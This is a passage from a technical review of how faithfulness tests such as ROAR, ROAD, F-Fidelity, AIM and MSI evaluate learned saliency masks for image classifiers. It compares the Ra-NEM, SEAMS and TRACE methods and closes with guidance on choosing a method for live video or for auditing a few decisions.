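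Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR underrates methods with negative attributions. Features that count against the predicted class rank last, so they stay in the image, and a new network can learn to recognise the object from them. They avoid this by keeping the top features instead of removing them. In their tests with 90% of the features removed, integrated gradients came first on all three datasets under this version, whereas all the methods scored worse than random under ROAR. But they expected integrated gradients to come first because of its theory, and they judged the tests partly by whether it did, which assumes some of what the tests should establish.

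Learned masks have no negative values, but a preservation mask can have the same problem because it hides evidence for rival classes. That evidence then stays in the image when ROAR removes the mask's top pixels.

ROAR has two further drawbacks for learned masks. First, it needs an explanation for every training image. SEAMS takes 40 seconds per image, so it would need about 590 days to process ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs on one graphics card. A mask network is fast enough to make this practical. Second, the retrained network may use features that the original ignored. If two features always carry the same information and the original network uses only the first, removing the first does not reduce accuracy, because the retrained network learns to use the second.

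*Recursive ROAR*, by Madsen and colleagues, handles such redundancy by recomputing the importance scores after each round of removal and retraining. If the first round removes "great" from a film review, the retrained model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method will rank "liked" highly in the next round.

A study of Recursive ROAR tested four importance measures on eight datasets with two kinds of language model, and no measure was consistently best. On medical records about diabetes, the gradient beat random removal only in the recursive version. Recursive ROAR recomputes the importance scores after each retraining, so after the first round they describe retrained models. It therefore evaluates the method that produced a mask rather than the particular mask made for the original model.

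### How a mask's shape can reveal the class

The retrained network can also learn to make predictions from the mask itself. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or right of an image. If the mask marks the object perfectly and grey replaces it, the network can still predict the side from the position of the grey area.

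They describe the effect with mutual information, written I, which measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixel values. The second term is the information in the mask's shape, and the third cancels it if the altered image does not reveal the mask.

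In the left/right example, with both classes equally common, the remaining pixel values contain 0 bits and the mask's shape contains 1 bit. The grey area reveals the mask, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. The retrained network can therefore classify every image correctly, and a perfect mask would look useless under ROAR. If the replacement left no trace of the mask, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0. In tests that keep the top features instead, the leak would make the mask look better than it is.

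Disturbing the mask is one way to check for a leak. The 2019 paper *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* describes images of the digits 0 to 4 with four solid rectangles added. When a mask network and a classifier were trained together on these images, the mask network often avoided the digit and encoded the answer in its selection of rectangles. The classifier was about 99% accurate, but adding a randomly placed transparent patch to the masks reduced its accuracy to about 33% for some digits, even though the patch reveals more of the image. When training included these random patches from the start, average accuracy on masks with patches stayed above 93%.

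### ROAD and noisy linear imputation

Rong and colleagues designed ROAD ("remove and debias") to make the mask's shape hard to detect. Its *noisy linear imputation* replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. For example, if three pixels in a row are missing between a brightness of 0.2 and one of 0.6, they become roughly 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which leaves no sharp edge where the mask was.

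With this replacement, Rong and colleagues found that they could skip retraining without significantly changing the results, which cut computation by up to 99%. The ranking of explanation methods also depended less on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first.

ROAD is a fairly independent test of SEAMS, which learns its masks with blurred and distorted copies of the image. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest by noisy linear imputation. SEAMS had the highest average target-class probability of the methods they tested, at 74.2% for one vision transformer and 76.3% for another.

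However, a longer search gave a worse result, with the probability falling from 79.6% after 50 steps to 73.1% after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer searches produce smaller masks, which rank fewer pixels. If a mask selects only 2% of the image, the other 8% in a 10% test comes from pixels it never meaningfully ranked. A fair test should therefore include the mask's own size among the sizes tested.

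*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD also favour blurry maps. In a ROAR test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than a more detailed map, but the detailed map matched them once it was smoothed. A likely reason is that removing pixels according to a smooth map takes out whole regions, while a detailed map leaves neighbouring pixels that contain much of the same information. A smooth mask should therefore have to beat equally smooth random masks, not just scattered random pixels.

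Like blur, ROAD can miss features that their surroundings predict, such as the colour of a clear sky.

### F-Fidelity

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) also retrains the model, but in a way that does not depend on the explanation being tested. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed and uses that copy to test every explanation method. Because the parts are removed at random, the copy cannot learn anything about the class from their shape.

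The test then removes only part of the explanation, chosen at random, and never more than the share β of the input that fine-tuning covered. For an explanation with s of the input's d features, the share it removes is

α = min(α₀, βd/s)

where α₀ is the share the user asks for. With 100 features, an explanation of 40, α₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the user asks to remove 20 features but the limit is 10, so α is 0.25. One score measures the loss of accuracy after removing part of the explanation, which should be large. The other measures the loss after removing part of the remaining input, which should be small.

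Zheng and colleagues checked whether F-Fidelity ranks explanations correctly by making good explanation methods worse with increasing amounts of random error. They therefore knew the correct order without knowing the true explanation of any input. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests across images, time series and text. A standard removal test without fine-tuning sometimes rated random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. This validation shows that F-Fidelity can detect added random error, but not that it can detect the more systematic fault in a mask that tricks the network.

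Removing only part of an explanation can also hide its importance. Suppose either "great" or "liked" is enough for a positive prediction, and a deletion mask correctly selects both. If the test removes half of the explanation, one of the words remains and the prediction doesn't change. The mask would score 0 for removal, as if neither word mattered. Repeating the test with different fractions removed, including the whole explanation when the mask is small, would show that the words do matter.

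### Adversarial replacement with AIM

*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, May 2026) replaces features with values designed to mislead the model. It first creates an adversarial copy of the input by repeatedly changing all the features slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, while keeping each feature within a small distance ε of its original value. It then copies the altered values into the original input, starting with either the most important features or the least important. If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should fall faster when the most important features are replaced first.

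A random ranking should give the same result in both orders. In tests on images, audio and recordings of brain activity, AIM generally came closer to this than zeros or an extended version of ROAD's interpolation did.

They also checked whether both orders ranked the explanation methods similarly. AIM was the most consistent in 30 of 48 combinations of data, model and type of feature, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. Its lead was small for images, where it was the most consistent in 5 of 9 combinations and interpolation in the other 4. Hsieh and colleagues warn that consistency does not guarantee an unbiased test. Some disagreement between the two orders can be correct, because a set of features can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it.

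The choice of replacement changed which method appeared most faithful. For images, a variant of Grad-CAM called SmoothGrad-CAM++ ranked first with AIM, while Grad-CAM ranked first with both zeros and interpolation. The study covered gradient methods and class activation maps but no learned masks.

AIM also measures how sensitive the model is to small changes, which differs from what most masks are meant to show. A mask that replaces features with zeros, for example, measures the effect of removing them completely. For a model with the score x₁ + 3x₂ and an input where x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1, setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 10, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3. With ε = 0.1, the adversarial values lower the score by 0.1 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₂, so x₂ now ranks above x₁. A mask that correctly ranks features by the effect of removing them could therefore do badly on AIM.

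### A penalty for masks that are too large

None of these procedures directly checks whether a mask is larger than necessary. In May 2026, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, proposed Minimality-Sufficiency Integration, or MSI, which subtracts the mask's size from a measure of its quality:

MSI = ½[(K − R) + (A − B)] − size

The mask consists of all pixels whose value exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, and its size is the share of the image it covers. K is the network's accuracy with only the mask visible, and R is its accuracy with only the rest visible. A is the average accuracy as the mask's pixels appear in order of importance. B is the average accuracy as they disappear in the same order, with the rest of the image already hidden.

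In their example, two masks for a picture of a handwritten digit both contain enough of the digit for a correct prediction, but one covers about a quarter of the picture and the other almost all of it.

| Measure | Smaller mask | Larger mask |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion area (high is good) | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Deletion area (low is good) | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Quality before the penalty | 0.864 | 0.868 |
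| Share of the picture covered | 0.247 | 0.887 |
| MSI (high is good) | 0.617 | −0.019 |

Insertion and deletion reward a mask for ranking the important pixels first, but they do not directly penalize it for marking many unnecessary pixels after them. MSI clearly separates the two masks.

The penalty is arbitrary in the same way as the size weight λ. Covering another 10% of the image always lowers the score by 0.1, so a correct mask for a model that relies on 60% of the image is penalized by 0.6. MSI is therefore more useful for comparing masks for the same prediction than for comparing different models. It also depends on the threshold. Halving every value in a soft mask leaves the order of the pixels unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 then gives an empty mask. Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives the highest MSI, but this should at least be done on images that aren't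 in the final test.

Singh and colleagues also trained a mask network, LAX, to optimise an approximation of MSI. On the digits, LAX had an MSI of 0.582, compared with 0.128 for the best existing method, and it also did better on insertion and deletion. On CIFAR-10 photographs, LAX also had the highest MSI, but its deletion area was 0.581, much worse than Grad-CAM's 0.384. They suggest that these photographs contain several informative regions. The high MSI is weak evidence in LAX's favour because LAX was trained for that measure.

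### Planted answers

A tester can compare a mask with a known answer by arranging in advance which feature the model has to use. Suppose the tester replaces every label in a two-class dataset with the result of a coin flip, then adds a small mark to each picture labelled 1. The original content no longer predicts the label, so a classifier that ignores the mark will be right only about half the time on new pictures. If a classifier is 99% accurate on them, it must be using the mark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues apply this idea in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). They weaken the link between the original features and the labels before adding a new cue.

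Even here, the correct mask is not completely certain. The classifier may use only one corner of the mark, in which case a mask that selects just that corner is faithful even though it overlaps little with the whole mark. For an unmarked picture, the evidence is the absence of a mark, so a preservation mask may be empty because the picture stays unmarked when everything in it is hidden.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learns to name the shape and another to name the digit. A faithful explanation must highlight a different object in the same picture for each network, so a method that outlines every object will fail. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Since guided backpropagation had failed the original randomisation test, the paper concludes that the results of that test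 depend on the data.

Success at finding planted cues only partly carries over to ordinary data. A planted cue is usually compact and decisive, so an optimiser can find it easily. In an ordinary photograph, the evidence may come from many overlapping features, and several masks may be equally good. Madsen and colleagues also cite a study that planted cues in real text and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, so a method that finds a cue in one classifier may miss it in another.

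Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses a strong, known cue is unlikely to find subtle ones. The test is most relevant when it uses the same kind of data and the same model architecture as the intended application. Gradually weakening the cue, or adding a second cue that is also sufficient on its own, would bring the test closer to ordinary conditions.

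### Matching tests to faults

The table lists the tests that are most likely to reveal each fault and those that a faulty mask may pass.

| Fault | Tests that can reveal it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The mask depends on the image but not on the model | Parameter randomisation; two-object pictures | ROAR, ROAD and MSI, if the mask outlines informative objects |
| The mask works only with the replacement used to train it | ROAD; insertion with a different replacement | Insertion with the same replacement; parameter randomisation |
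| The mask's shape reveals the class | Random changes to the mask; using the mask on an unrelated image | Retraining on the features the mask keeps |
| The mask omits a second, sufficient piece of evidence | Deletion; the K − R term in MSI | Insertion; ROAD with only the top features kept |
| The mask is larger than necessary | MSI; smaller masks for the same prediction | Insertion and deletion; parameter randomisation |
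| The mask selects informative features that the model ignores | AIM; planted cues the model is known to ignore | ROAR, because the retrained model may use them |
| The masked input restores the output through different internal features | The black-image and clean-support tests | Insertion; MSI; parameter randomisation |

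## Comparing learned masks with other attributions

In 2026, three studies compared new ways of finding masks with older attribution methods. Ra-NEM trains a mask network, SEAMS optimises a separate mask for each image, and TRACE searches over combinations of image regions. Each method did best on most of the main tests in its own study. No study compared the three methods with one another, and each study measured success differently.

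### Ra-NEM on four classifiers

Møller and colleagues compared nine methods on four classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet validation images. They trained the mask networks on 10,000 other images from the same set. Each score in the table is the insertion area, with blur as the replacement, minus the deletion area, with zeros as the replacement, so higher scores are better. NEMt is the earlier mask network, and Grad-SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. The times are averages on an RTX 4090 graphics card and exclude training.

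| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.004 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | – | 0.455 | 0.240 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 | 0.005 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 | 12.835 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 | 0.013 |
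| Extremal perturbations | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.474 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 4.672 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 | 0.092 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.389 | 0.311 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.343 | 0.014 |
| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

Ra-NEM has the highest average and the shortest time. The information bottleneck's average covers only the three convolutional networks, because Møller and colleagues knew of no version for vision transformers. On those three networks, Ra-NEM averages 0.490 and RISE 0.451.

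Some of Ra-NEM's leads on single classifiers are uncertain. Its differences from RISE on ResNet50 and from integrated gradients on ViT did not reach the study's significance threshold. Five repeat training runs on ResNet50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the table, and their mean is only 0.023 above RISE's score.

On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth. The four higher-ranked methods all tend to produce smooth maps, and Møller and colleagues think such maps may suit VGG16 better than they suit ConvNeXt or ViT. They also note that a trained mask network predicts a map without checking it against the classifier's output, so it sometimes highlights the wrong area.

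Two errors in the paper's main text affect comparisons. A table for ResNet50 lists 0.343 for Grad-SHAP, 0.374 for integrated gradients and 0.294 for the gradient, but these are averages over all four classifiers. The correct scores, from the supplement, are 0.389, 0.397 and 0.396, still far below Ra-NEM's. The error matters more for FORgrad, a filter that removes high-frequency noise from gradients. FORgrad appears to raise the gradient's score from 0.294 to 0.308, but if 0.308 is a ResNet50 result, the filter lowered the score from 0.396 to 0.308. The second error is in Ra-NEM's lead over NEMt on ConvNeXt, which the text gives as 0.095 and the detailed results as 0.028.

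The choice of replacement matters much more in testing than in training. On ConvNeXt, training with blur, noise, zeros or a mixture of them gave scores between 0.450 and 0.468, while testing with blur alone instead of zeros alone cut Ra-NEM's score by 0.205. Ra-NEM did better than RISE and integrated gradients with every replacement. RISE did better than integrated gradients with each single replacement, but worse in the main test, which combined blur and zeros.

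Møller and colleagues also measured how much of the image they had to replace with zeros, in order of importance, before the predicted class changed. Ra-NEM was not directly trained to minimise this amount. On ResNet50, the class changed after they replaced 16.8% of the image using Ra-NEM's ranking, 24.2% using RISE's and 31.3% using integrated gradients'. On ConvNeXt, the figures were 21.2%, 43.8% and 53.2%. These results are better evidence for Ra-NEM than its insertion score, which is close to what it was trained to optimise.

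### SEAMS on two vision transformers

Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS on two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, using only images that the classifier got right. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, of the correct class on ViT-B/16 for SEAMS and five of the nine methods it was compared with. DAVE and LeGrad are gradient-based methods for vision transformers. iGOS++ optimises a mask for each image using integrated gradients.

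| Method | Least important pixels removed first (high is good) | ROAD, top 10% kept (high is good) | ROAD, top 20% kept (high is good) | ROAD, most important removed first (low is good) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 | 49.4 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 56.4 | 70.7 | 64.7 | 1.1 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8 | 67.5 | 27.4 | 21.7 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 26.0 | 53.4 | 23.2 | – |
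| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 40.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 | 75.3 | 51.2 | 1.2 |

The first measure, which the paper calls deletion, replaces pixels with the average colour. SEAMS scores best on deletion and on both tests that keep only the top pixels. On DeiT-III-B/16, it beats DAVE, again the second-best method, by 17 points when 10% of the pixels are kept.

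SEAMS did less well when ROAD removed the most important pixels first, coming fourth on ViT-B/16 and third on DeiT-III-B/16. This is expected of a preservation mask, which can leave out evidence that would also have been sufficient. In photographs of several similar objects, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS selected one or a few of them, while DAVE highlighted them all.

The 10% test is also easier than it looks. ROAD fills each gap from neighbouring pixels, so it can rebuild much of a picture from pixels scattered evenly across it. On 100 images with the smaller ViT-S/16, a random 10% of the pixels gave a probability of 51.6%, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS and 28.3% for integrated gradients. Since random selection also beats integrated gradients on this test, doing so is weak evidence that a mask is good. With 20% of the pixels, SEAMS led random selection by more, with 81.3% compared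 with 66.1%.

SEAMS's lead also shrank on medical images. When the least important pixels were removed first from photographs of premature babies' retinas, SEAMS scored 65.9 and SmoothGrad scored 62.8, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Each mask in the main comparison was the median of three 500-step searches, which together took 6,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier. Much shorter searches did nearly as well. The table shows results for 100 images on ViT-B/16.

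| Steps | Seconds per image | Least important removed first | ROAD, top 10% kept | ROAD, top 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9 | 64.9 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 66.5 | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| 500 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 80.1 |

The 10% score falls after 200 steps because longer searches produce smaller masks that rank fewer pixels. Even so, on these measures 200 steps did at least as well as 500 in less than half the time.

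### Agreement between seeds and architectures

As noted in the previous section, SEAMS masks for the class probability agree much more between random seeds than between architectures. Trędowicz and colleagues found the same pattern when SEAMS preserved either of two internal representations. Across all three targets, correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 between seeds and 0.27 to 0.33 between ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny.

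However, every search starts from the same uniform mask. The seeds change only the random distortions and crops, so the high agreement does not show that a search from a different starting mask would reach the same result.

The correlation between architectures is about as low as the 0.278 that Trędowicz and colleagues found between masks for a trained network and for one with random weights. But the selected pixels overlapped more between architectures (0.12 to 0.13) than between the trained and random networks (0.04).

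The two architectures do not necessarily rely on different evidence, since both sets of pixels are useful to both networks. When the researchers kept the top 10% of pixels from ConvNeXt-Tiny's masks, ViT-S/16 gave the correct class a probability of 60.3%, slightly more than the 58.8% it gave with its own masks. A high sufficiency score therefore does not show that a mask is specific to the network it explains.

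### TRACE and search over regions

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, avoid gradients altogether. Their method, TRACE, looks for the best set of a fixed size:

1. Divide the image into 64 regions.
2. Draw 32 random sets of eight regions with the Gumbel top-k trick.
3. Run the model on each set, with the other regions replaced, and record the score.
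4. Keep the seven best sets, and make the regions that occur often in them more likely in the next draw.
5. Repeat for five rounds and return the best set found.

This takes at most 160 runs, although there are about 4.4 billion possible sets. Gu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of the sets score at least 80% as well as the best one, 160 random draws would have an 80% chance of finding one of them. If each round also raised the odds of drawing a good set by half, the chance would be 98.5%. The 1% is an assumption, so the calculation shows only that such a small search could plausibly work.

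Search can compete with gradient-trained masks because it has far fewer units to choose from and tests complete binary sets. It can therefore find two regions that matter only together, even if neither has a useful gradient alone. Large regions also make it harder for a mask to form fine patterns that trick the network. But TRACE cannot separate details within a region.

Gu and colleagues get a full ranking by putting TRACE's regions first and ordering the rest with another search. Greedy search tries every remaining region at each step and adds the best one. PhaseWin is a faster approximation of greedy search. The table shows results on photographs that ResNet-101 classified correctly.

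| Method | Insertion area (high is good) | Deletion area (low is good) | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |
| Greedy search | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 0.821 | 0.158 | 1,520 |
| PhaseWin | 0.804 | 0.148 | 1,750 |
| RISE | 0.622 | 0.248 | – |
| iGOS++ | 0.484 | 0.356 | – |

Starting with TRACE improved insertion and required fewer passes, but made deletion slightly worse. All four searches did far better than iGOS++, the gradient-trained mask. But the searches had an advantage because they directly maximised what the insertion curve measures, the model's score on sets of regions.

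Gu and colleagues also started greedy search from a gradient-trained soft mask. On 100 images with another classifier, CLIP ViT-L/14, the insertion area was 0.872 when the search started from TRACE, about 0.826 from random regions and at most 0.821 from the soft mask. This is weak evidence against gradient-trained masks in general, because the soft mask was optimised for only 25 steps and its objective combined preservation with deletion, while insertion area measures only preservation.

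TRACE saves the most computation when the user needs one small mask and no ranking. Gu and colleagues tested this on two models that answer questions about pictures, using cases where the model had misjudged whether an object was present. A mask repairs the error if the model answers correctly given only the selected regions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: repaired | Forward passes | LLaVA-v1.5-7B: repaired | Forward passes |
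|---|---|---|---|---|
| One TRACE mask | 94.4% | 165 | 96.0% | 164 |
| PhaseWin ranking | 99.6% | 2,061 | 99.0% | 1,708 |
| Greedy ranking | 99.3% | 4,092 | 99.3% | 4,241 |
| iGOS++ ranking | 72.6% | – | 70.3% | – |

On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, greedy search used about 25 times as many passes as TRACE to repair another 5% of the cases. A ranking also counted as successful if it produced a repair at any mask size, while TRACE had only one attempt. A repair shows that the selected regions are enough for the right answer, but not which parts of the picture caused the wrong one.

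### Why the scores cannot be pooled

On ViT-S/16, SEAMS has an insertion area 0.565 above its deletion area. The equivalent figure for Ra-NEM on ViT is 0.506. This difference doesn't show that SEAMS is better, because the two tests used different classifiers and images, and the SEAMS test replaced pixels with grey while the Ra-NEM test used blur and zeros. Changing only the replacement moved Ra-NEM's score on ConvNeXt by 0.205, more than three times the difference between the two methods' figures.

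The studies also remove pixels in different orders. A low deletion score is good in the Ra-NEM and TRACE studies, but a high one is good in the main SEAMS comparison, which removes the least important pixels first.

The results of shared baselines also vary between studies, so they do not solve the problem. iGOS++ was the strongest of the methods compared with SEAMS on DeiT-III-B/16 when the least important pixels were removed first, but it did much worse than RISE in the TRACE study. Møller and colleagues ran extremal perturbations with a single mask area of 10%, although a mask of one size does not rank all the pixels. They acknowledge that this may bias the comparison.

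Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how the replacement for deleted patches affects deletion scores for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. With black patches, the deletion areas of the gradient-based methods ranged from 0.346 to 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. They then blocked the patches inside the transformer, which required no replacement. The methods scored between 0.336 and 0.417, and the random order scored 0.512. Black patches had hidden almost all the difference between an informative ranking and a random one. The study included no learned masks, and its classifier was only 57% accurate, but the same problem could affect any test that uses an extreme replacement.

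Poolpol and colleagues also found that methods do better when they are given the class to explain. Grad-CAM's deletion area worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 when they averaged its maps over all the classes. A comparison between a class-specific method and a general one therefore partly reflects the information each is given.

Researchers may even disagree about whether a high or low score is better. Trędowicz and colleagues let an attacker make small changes to the 5% of pixels ranked highest by each method. On ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded on 85.2% of images with SEAMS's pixels and 98.8% with those of integrated gradients. They count the lower rate as a sign of stability. In AIM, the adversarial test from the previous section, changing the most important features should do the most damage, so the lower rate would count against SEAMS.

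### Choosing a method for two users

The table gives estimates of total computing time based on the published timings for vision transformers. The SEAMS timings come from an older graphics card, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Method | 20 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Under 1 second | 20 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 2 seconds | 3.4 hours |
| Ra-NEM, including training | 15 minutes | 24 minutes |
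| SEAMS, 50 steps | 1.6 minutes | 5.7 days |
| SEAMS, 500 steps | 16 minutes | 57 days |

A user who wants to explain a classifier's output on every image of a live video at 30 images per second has 0.033 seconds per image, which rules out SEAMS, TRACE and integrated gradients. Ra-NEM and Grad-CAM++ are both fast enough, and the better choice depends on the classifier. On ViT, Ra-NEM scored 0.506 and Grad-CAM++ 0.254, so training a mask network is worthwhile. Grad-CAM++ is the better choice on VGG16, where it scored 0.502 against Ra-NEM's 0.395 and needs no training. A user who chooses Ra-NEM should retrain it whenever the classifier changes. Training took 12 to 16 minutes in the study.

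*Learn to Rank* is a compromise if a few of the live images need closer attention. It trains its mask network on both insertion and deletion, and it can refine an individual map with a few gradient steps through the classifier.

The other user is auditing 20 disputed decisions. Training Ra-NEM for so few images would save almost no time, and it would give the auditor predicted masks that nobody had checked against the classifier's output. If the auditor has access to the classifier's gradients, optimising a separate mask for each image is the better choice. The auditor should optimise both a deletion mask and a preservation mask such as SEAMS, since the two can give different explanations.

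If the auditor can only send images to the classifier and read its scores, they can't use SEAMS but can still use TRACE. TRACE would need about 3,300 runs for the 20 images, compared with about 82,000 for greedy search. The auditor has to choose the mask's size in advance and should try several sizes, because the best small set of regions may not be part of the best larger set. In the tests on CLIP ViT-L/14, on average only 43% of the top four regions in TRACE's eight-region masks were also in its four-region masks.

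The auditor can still use gradient methods as a quick second check. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found a similar trade-off for models that label every part of an image. A method that hid regions did best on deletion, while a gradient method was faster and more stable.

With only 20 cases, the auditor also has time for checks that would be too slow for live use, such as repeating each search from a different starting mask, changing the replacement, and comparing the result with random masks of the same size. The black-image and clean-support tests are worth adding if the auditor can access the network's internals. None of the three studies reported these two tests, so their high scores do not rule out rerouting.
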